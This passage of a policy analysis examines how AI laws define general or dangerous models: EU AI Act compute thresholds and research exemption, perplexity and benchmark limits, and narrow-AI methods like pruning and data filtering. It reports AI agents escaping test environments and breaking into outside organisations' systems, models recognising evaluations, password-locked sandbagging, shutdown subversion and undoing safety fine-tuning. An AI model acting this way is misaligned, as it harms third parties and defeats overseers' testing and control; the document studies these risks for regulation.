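The provider can contest the presumption. For example, a company that uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out to be mediocre can send the Commission actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model falls well short of the best. The company bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the company succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially.

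A company may not argue that its safeguards make a powerful model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. This seems right, since a company could otherwise exempt itself from the rules by promising to follow them.

Officials can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on their own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission. The Act thus gives some weight to the property that matters most in ControlAI's draft bill. But officials can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model of viral genomes can't pose "systemic risk" in the legal sense, whatever its capabilities.

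The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, and the Commission confirms that this level isn't fixed. A new model can therefore fall outside the class despite having the same capabilities as one that belonged to it two years earlier, including any ability to help someone make a weapon.

### When an altered model gets a new provider

Under the guidelines, whether an altered model counts as a new one depends first on who altered it. If the original provider did, it is still the same model, and its lifecycle for legal purposes begins at the start of its "large pre-training run", the expensive first stage of training.

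Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, with a threshold of more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with presumed systemic risk from scratch. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

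A hospital that fine-tunes a general model to read scans therefore doesn't take on the duties of a company like OpenAI, which is sensible. But neither does a start-up that cheaply fine-tunes a published model to break into networks, however well the model does it.

The rule also depends on what the modifier knows. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the cut-off for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is a tenth of the cut-off that would apply if the modifier knew the true figure.

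### The 2026 test escapes and the research exemption

In 2026, models from several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had guessed login details and entered three companies' systems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

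These looked like obvious cases for the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that include loss of control. But according to Constantin, lawyers told reporters in October that the Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

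*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face case gave the broadest confirmed role in the attack to an "internal-only research model". If OpenAI had never sold that model and was only testing it, a literal reader would conclude that the Act didn't apply. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. Most product laws work this way, since a faulty toaster can't hurt the public while it is still in the factory.

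The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply across a model's whole life, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. This is persuasive if the provider eventually releases the model. If the model never leaves the company, the Commission is assuming the point in dispute, unless the model came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale, in which case the Commission could treat the two as a single model. The outcome may therefore depend on the model's development history, which OpenAI knows much better than the regulator.

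Under the guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can also count as placing it on the market if the processes involved are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU. A company that used its research model to build or run a public chatbot might meet this test, but one that only ran the model in safety exercises probably wouldn't. Apollo Research similarly argues that there is a case for applying the Act once a company deploys an AI system internally.

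The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about it. Hugging Face's servers were real, but an accidental escape doesn't fit this definition well. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of its own incidents that it had told its models they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Read literally, the Act would cover a company that carefully planned a trial on real systems but might not cover one that reached them by mistake.

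Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct, and the guidelines don't bind it. The lawyers' reading is closer to the exemption's wording, at least for a model a company keeps entirely to itself. But it defeats much of the purpose of the systemic-risk rules and would reward companies for keeping their most capable models in-house.

### What the Commission has done about it

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the escapes, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews.

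On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then challenge the quality of the companies' risk assessments, and might not have to prove that the Act regulates every test.

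The rules on reporting incidents raise the same question. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged another case, in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. OpenAI didn't file a report on that case, though the Act apparently required one. If it did, the Act's duties already extend to at least some testing.

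Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest powers may not suit the problem. Banning a model from the European market does little if it was never for sale there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and is using another. He suggests requiring specific precautions, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the fault.

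### Changes since the Act took effect

The oldest part of the Act, the list of high-risk uses, has hardly been tested. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before the deadline, so the duties for uses in Annex III now start in December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. Nobody yet knows how easily providers will evade the purpose test by describing their products carefully.

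The Commission must consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing (European Commission, 2025). Before passing the Act, legislators narrowed the list's reach by exempting systems that perform only "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories, and don't profile people. The exemption spares harmless office software, but it adds another vague word for providers to argue about.

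The compute figures have had more obvious problems. During consultation in 2025, the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, then raised it to 10^23, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. The Commission explained that several of its examples below the higher figure were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Officials raised the threshold to avoid burdening the people who made these models, which was a reasonable aim but has little to do with how general the models are.

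The 10^25 FLOP threshold has the opposite problem, because it is fixed while training compute keeps growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that pace has continued, the largest training runs have grown roughly 25-fold since the Act came into force. The threshold was meant to identify the most advanced models, but it increasingly covers ordinary ones, whose providers must then comply or prove that their models don't belong in the category. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but the Act doesn't raise it automatically.

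It is unclear how many models this affects. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list appears to be public, and neither does a count of general-purpose models. The nearest figure is the more than 30 providers that received the Commission's first requests for information, according to a report that Soares cites. That figure counts companies rather than models, and it doesn't show how many of them make models with systemic risk.

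The EU AI Act's broad definition of an AI system seems to do less harm than critics of AI definitions might expect. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 100 legal definitions and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a sundial as AI. It takes the EU's definition as its main example because that type is the most common. But meeting the EU's definition usually has few consequences by itself, because the expensive duties depend on a further test, such as whether the system has a listed use or involves a general-purpose model.

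Academic researchers have more reason to complain, because they routinely publish their models alongside their papers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that this can bring them under the Act and subject them to duties written for companies like Meta and Google. The 10^23 figure should keep most of them out of the general-purpose rules, and models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. But the research exemption depends on whether a model has been released, not on how dangerous it is. If the lawyers are right about testing, a doctoral student who uploads a small model could face more legal risk under the Act than a company whose unreleased model has broken into another organisation's servers.

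## Whether generality and danger can be measured in advance

Any law that bans AI systems for what they can do needs a way to measure their capabilities before they do harm. The EU presumes systemic risk based on training compute, which is the easiest thing to measure.

### How engineers count training compute

The formula of six operations per parameter for each training token follows from how a language model learns. The model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when it predicts a token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

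6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training compute is easy to miscalculate for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. An official who counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

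Ansari gives three reasons why compute appeals to regulators. Large training runs use so much electricity and equipment that they are hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and operations can be counted. California legislators set further criteria for a definition in SB 53, a 2025 law that makes frontier developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the agency must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

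Compute does well on the first two points and badly on the third. Ansari found that European and American rules relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent way to verify them. In a cooperative data centre, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the training.

### A model that counts in Europe but not in Korea

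Most legislators outside Europe have chosen a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. Llama 3.1 falls between the two.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Llama 3.1 above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | None for general models | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 10^26 | Compute must have cost more than $100 million | No |
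| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The system must also be highly advanced and pose serious risks | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The provider can contest the presumption | Yes |

Llama 3.1 is above Europe's threshold for systemic risk, so Meta must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks or show that the model doesn't belong in the category. Meta has until August 2027 to do this because the model came out before the rules applied. The same model is well below Korea's threshold for safety duties. Nobody has shown that danger begins at either threshold.

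California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so overreach does less harm than it would in a law with long prison sentences. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks for future policies.

### How the compute thresholds have drifted

California's legislators expected their threshold to cover too many models over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that they required the annual review partly because better computing and growing investment would push more models past 10^26 operations. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited a forecast of about ten such models by 2026, with rapid growth afterwards.

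The threshold also covered too little. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). One reply to that post points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

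Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" under SB 53 if it had trained even one model above the compute threshold. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a frontier model wouldn't apply to its models below the threshold, however capable they were. Models can become more capable without crossing the threshold mainly because developers have found better training methods. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score, notes that improved software lets a model reach the same capability with less compute.

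The EU's lower threshold, 10^25, increasingly includes ordinary models, so it seems too low to pick out the best models, while 10^26 seems too high to include all of the best ones. A number in between wouldn't solve the problem, because an inefficient developer can use more compute than Anthropic and end up with a worse model.

Distillation makes it unclear which training compute counts toward the total. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method in which a developer trains several specialist "teacher" models and then distils them into a single student. DeepSeek V4 and other recent models were trained this way. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications "applied to the model", so a developer could argue that the teachers' training doesn't count because it wasn't applied to the student. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also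 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, although legislators later agreed to bring the act closer to California's law.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the formula well either. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and much of the compute is used to make the attempts. Lambert says this stage now generally takes more compute than the first. The developer Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. An estimate based on Beam's parameters and pretraining text would miss more than half of its compute.

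A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses when it answers. Writing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about a hundred times as many operations, and it may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. A customer who pays for the extra reasoning therefore gets a more capable system than the one the law classified, even though the training compute is the same. Aguirre's proposal to cap the compute used to run AI would deal with this, but regulators would then have to monitor models for as long as anyone used them.

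### Scoring a model against a person

The alternative is to test what the model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the theory that psychologists use to design many human intelligence tests. Each of these ten contributes up to 10% of the score:

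- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving memories accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored just under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories because it couldn't keep learning from experience as an employee does.

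This is a much better test of generality than compute. It specifies which human is the standard, and a protein-structure predictor would score close to zero. But a law would also have to set the score at which a system counts as general. A model with full marks for everything except long-term memory would score 90%, and the paper compares its condition to amnesia. Developers can also work around a weakness, for example by letting a model with poor long-term memory consult a long file of notes. The paper treats this as disguising the gap, but a legislator might reasonably care only whether the system can do the job.

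None of the ten abilities is dangerous in itself. A model could be an excellent hacker without any long-term memory, and even a model with a perfect score might be unable to defeat an army. A legislature that used this score to ban general models would be assuming that generality brings danger.

### Whether the American bill already covers today's models

The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill also describes systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. Two results from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, show how hard it is to say whether any current model fits this description.

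FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult mathematical problems. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Very few mathematicians could come close to that score, because the problems span many specialities.

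Two months later Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

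Those two models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, so a law that used the index would treat them as equals, even though they are 17 points apart on work that somebody needed done.

The summary's literal wording probably covers both models, because "a broad range" doesn't mean every task and "humans" doesn't mean Epoch's researchers. The models can write a working program, translate a contract into Japanese and solve university mathematics problems, none of which the average adult can do. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

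But the bill's sponsors don't seem to think they are banning products already on sale. Their plan includes a separate pause on "advanced AI development", which would have little effect if the most advanced models were already illegal. When Sanders announced the bill, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a far higher standard. A court might therefore read the definition narrowly, but a company would be taking a large risk by relying on that. Naming the comparison group in the bill would remove most of the doubt. The ban would probably apply now if the group were average adults, but Epoch's results suggest that it wouldn't yet apply if the group were competent professionals doing their own jobs.

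### What happens to a fixed score

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was a standard test of general knowledge when researchers published it in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies have since stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%. If a legislature in 2020 had defined superintelligence as 95% on MMLU, no model would ever have met the definition, whatever else it could do.

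METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no maximum score. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

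At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year. It would reach a legal limit of 40 hours (one working week) in about two months and a limit of 2,000 hours (about a working year) in 22 months, less than the two years that American law allows between reviews of the select agent list. The trend might slow down, but it has recently sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

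A fixed score meant to identify the most advanced models will go out of date, as the EU's threshold has. But if the score marks a level of ability that legislators consider too dangerous for any company to build, it doesn't become wrong just because models approach it quickly, in the same way that a speed limit doesn't need to rise when cars get faster. Legislators who want such a limit have very little time to pass it, and they need to be confident that they have chosen the right level.

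Time horizons get harder to measure as they grow. To test whether a model can do 200-hour tasks, METR needs to know which tasks take people that long. Timing one person on each of 50 such tasks would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one employee's time, and the results might be out of date before a regulator used them.

METR's measure is closer than most to what ControlAI's draft bill would regulate, because it tests whether a model can finish a long job without help. But the bill covers skills such as hacking and acquiring money, and a model's record on software tasks may not predict those skills well.

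Measurement problems may also help explain why few governments have tried to ban AI capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what someone does with an AI system as on what a system can do.

### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI has proposed a measurement that developers can make during training without an exam. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposed measurement came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who had published the company's own figures eight days earlier.

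Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the four correct tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

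Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In this example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

A legal limit based on perplexity would suit campaigners who want to protect specialised AI, because a protein-structure predictor doesn't predict ordinary text and would never approach the limit. A regulator could also act early, since developers track perplexity throughout the first stage of training and could stop when it fell to an agreed figure. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would still apply to a company whose better training methods achieved the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute.

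Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. This table gives the loss of four of them and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, as Faisal reports them.

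| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only loss would have concluded that the models had hardly improved.

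Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so a limit meant to improve safety could reduce it. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one measure over another, but the mismatch is visible in the table.

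Companies are also hard to compare, because each divides text into tokens differently. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 130. If one model's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, and the second model appears to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Regulators could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters, as researchers sometimes do. Every company would also need to use the same test passages and keep them out of its training data.

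A regulator could not tell from any of this how dangerous a model is. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. This is a reasonable argument for stopping to check before going further, but a much weaker basis for a criminal definition, because a prosecutor could prove that a model had reached a loss of 0.69 without being able to say what harm it could do.

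Kaplan would instead combine three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The third measurement is close to the "accelerant" in ControlAI's draft and would quantify what the draft leaves to an expert's judgement.

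### Models that suspect a test

Every test of behaviour relies on the model acting the same way afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. A model that suspects it is being tested both in tests and in ordinary use might behave the same way in both settings. And a model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave well. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 had been told they were in a simulation. But if a model can reliably tell a test from real use, good test results are weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Pachocki expects models to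 get better at noticing evaluations as their loss falls.

The problem is worse for some legal tests than for others. A model can't fake a proof it can't find, so a high score in mathematics is good evidence of ability even if the model suspects a test. But it could deliberately score low, and it could easily accept a shutdown command while it thought an evaluator was watching. The American summary lists subverting shutdown as a dangerous capability, so a regulator would have to test for behaviour that a model could change during the test.

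In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had exploited predictable emissions tests by programming diesel cars to recognise a test and run more cleanly until it ended. The law already banned such software, so the company paid billions of dollars in penalties and some managers went to prison. European regulators then added emissions tests on real roads. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company wanting it to, and prosecutors would then have nobody to blame. The closest equivalent to a road test is observing the model in real use, but if the model is dangerous, that may be too late to prevent harm.

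Testers can sometimes uncover a model's hidden abilities by fine-tuning it. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a small number of good answers was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. A law could therefore require companies to let regulators fine-tune a model before testing it. The method is less useful when testers can't produce good answers, which is likely to happen more often as models become more capable than the people who test them.

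A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but passing one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. This makes the burden of proof as important as the definition. If the state must prove that a model is dangerous, a model that hides its abilities will stay legal. If the developer must prove that it is safe, no current test would be enough for a highly capable general-purpose model, so a law written to ban superintelligence would in practice ban many of the most advanced models.

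## Whether a specialised system stays specialised

Even if a regulator correctly certifies a model as specialised, the certificate is useful only while the model stays specialised. A customer might retrain the model or connect it to other software that supplies capabilities it lacks. A developer may also be unable to make a good specialised model without making a general one first.

### Making a narrow system

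Today's best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and most specialised products are fine-tuned general models. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether developers start from general models merely for convenience or because some narrow skills are hard to learn without broad training.

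The experiment used a puzzle about odd and even numbers. A small neural network receives a row of 64 bits (zeros and ones) and four switches. Each switch stands for a different group of four bits, but the network has to learn which ones. When one switch is on, the network must output whether that group contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it must do the same for the 16 bits together, which is the narrow skill in this experiment.

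None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-bit question learned to answer it, even after two billion examples. When training also included the four easier questions, 27 of 40 networks learned it, usually within about 200 million examples.

The 16-bit question is so hard on its own because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than a coin toss, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Once a network can answer for each group of four, it can combine the answers. For example, if the groups contain 1, 2, 3 and 0 ones, two of the groups have an odd number of ones, so the total, 6, is even.

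If many useful skills build on each other like this, a ban on training general models would also prevent developers from making some specialised ones. The experiment can't show how common such skills are. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a vast body of text.

A developer who already has a general model can cut it down by pruning. The developer estimates how much each of the network's neurons (its small computing units) contributes to the narrow task, deletes those that contribute least, and trains the rest a little more to repair the damage. Researchers compared pruning with distillation and with training a small model from scratch. On the task of recognising handwritten even digits, only pruning reliably produced a network that was 97% accurate with fewer than 25 internal neurons. They also pruned a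 Llama language model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python code. For a given size and amount of new training data, the pruned model did better than models they distilled or trained from scratch.

Pruning requires a general model, so a law that relied on it would have to let somebody train one. A licensed laboratory could perhaps train the general model and release only the pruned version.

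A smaller model isn't necessarily a narrower one. Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether their digit and Python models had lost other skills, and one of their results suggests that the Python model may not have lost much. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. The model's Python skills don't seem to be confined to separate neurons, so there may be no way to remove its other skills without also damaging its Python skills.

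The puzzle networks had the same problem. After pruning a network to keep one family of questions, the team could often recover some of its ability on another family with a little extra training. But when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

Whether this would work on a large language model may depend on why such models are general. If a model has learned a huge collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract a few of them. But if one general method of reasoning underlies all its skills, as Michaud and colleagues consider possible, it could be hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

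### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A developer can instead keep a model general but stop it from learning a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by removing text related to biological threats before training. Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stronger version deleted all the flagged documents. The weaker version did the same except in the data for the last stage of training, where a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. This reduced the share deleted at that stage from 9.4% to 5%, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged material harmless.

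The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Filtering the text added less than 1% to the compute. On questions about a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the models trained on filtered text did much worse than one trained on unfiltered text, and in one question format they did no better than guessing. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

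The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to learning the missing subject, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

However, the protection has a large gap, because a filtered model can still use a passage containing the answer if someone supplies it. A model with a search engine might therefore find what its developer had left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information gains little from the model. This is reasonable for a simple fact, but less so if the model is better than the person at working out how to use the information.

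Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes found the resulting models easier to prompt into bad behaviour. Of the four precursor skills in ControlAI's draft bill, designing weapons therefore looks the easiest to limit by filtering and manipulating people the hardest, because manipulation requires few specialised facts.

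Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a more precise filter. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless test case, but keep biology. If an article about farming mentioned a disease, they hid the medical words from the training process and kept the rest. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

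The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They became slightly worse at biology but no worse at unrelated subjects. Filtering also worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to relearn the missing subject.

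Filtering one subject out of a general-purpose model's training data still leaves a general-purpose model. If the model knew nothing about viruses but matched human experts at everything else, the American bill would ban it under the human-level test. Such filtering is therefore more useful under a law that prohibits particular dangerous abilities than under one that prohibits generality.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

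Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on a new set of examples. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on scans and radiologists' reports, the training pushes the model towards writing better reports. The training isn't designed to remove the model's ability to program, though that ability may decline as a side effect.

O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study in which Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. Those abilities can seem to be gone, but a little more training restores them. This supports the view of Wang and colleagues that a general model remains general after someone fine-tunes it for one task. Rathi and Radford likewise describe an ability as "extremely hard" to remove once a model has learned it.

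Someone with the weights can also usually undo restrictions that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to refuse certain requests. This takes modest retraining and may happen by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models with suppressed biological knowledge and trained them further on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the suppression quickly stopped working. The same training didn't change models that had never learned the subject. A hospital could therefore remove a restriction by fine-tuning a model on its own records, without intending to or finding out.

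The Sanders-Casar summary counts a system as superintelligent if someone could easily modify it to match human abilities. A court would have to decide what "easily" means, starting with who would be modifying the system. An expert team with the published weights can do much more than a customer who can only send the model questions.

The court would also have to decide which costs count. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining that took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. That is far below the one-third of original compute at which the EU usually treats a modified model as having a new provider. Continuing the retraining would have cost little. But the researchers think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000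 to make. That expense would stop most students, but not a company that would otherwise have to spend hundreds of millions on its own model.

Proving that a model is easy to modify would also be awkward, because the best way is to modify it, and an expert witness who succeeded would have built a banned system. The law would need an exception for authorised testers. It could also replace "easily" with a specific budget, such as five engineers working for three months with $1 million. The figures would be arbitrary, but a developer could test a model against them before releasing it.

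### Combining narrow parts

Someone can also give a language model new abilities without changing its weights, by giving it access to tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the information the tool needs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request.

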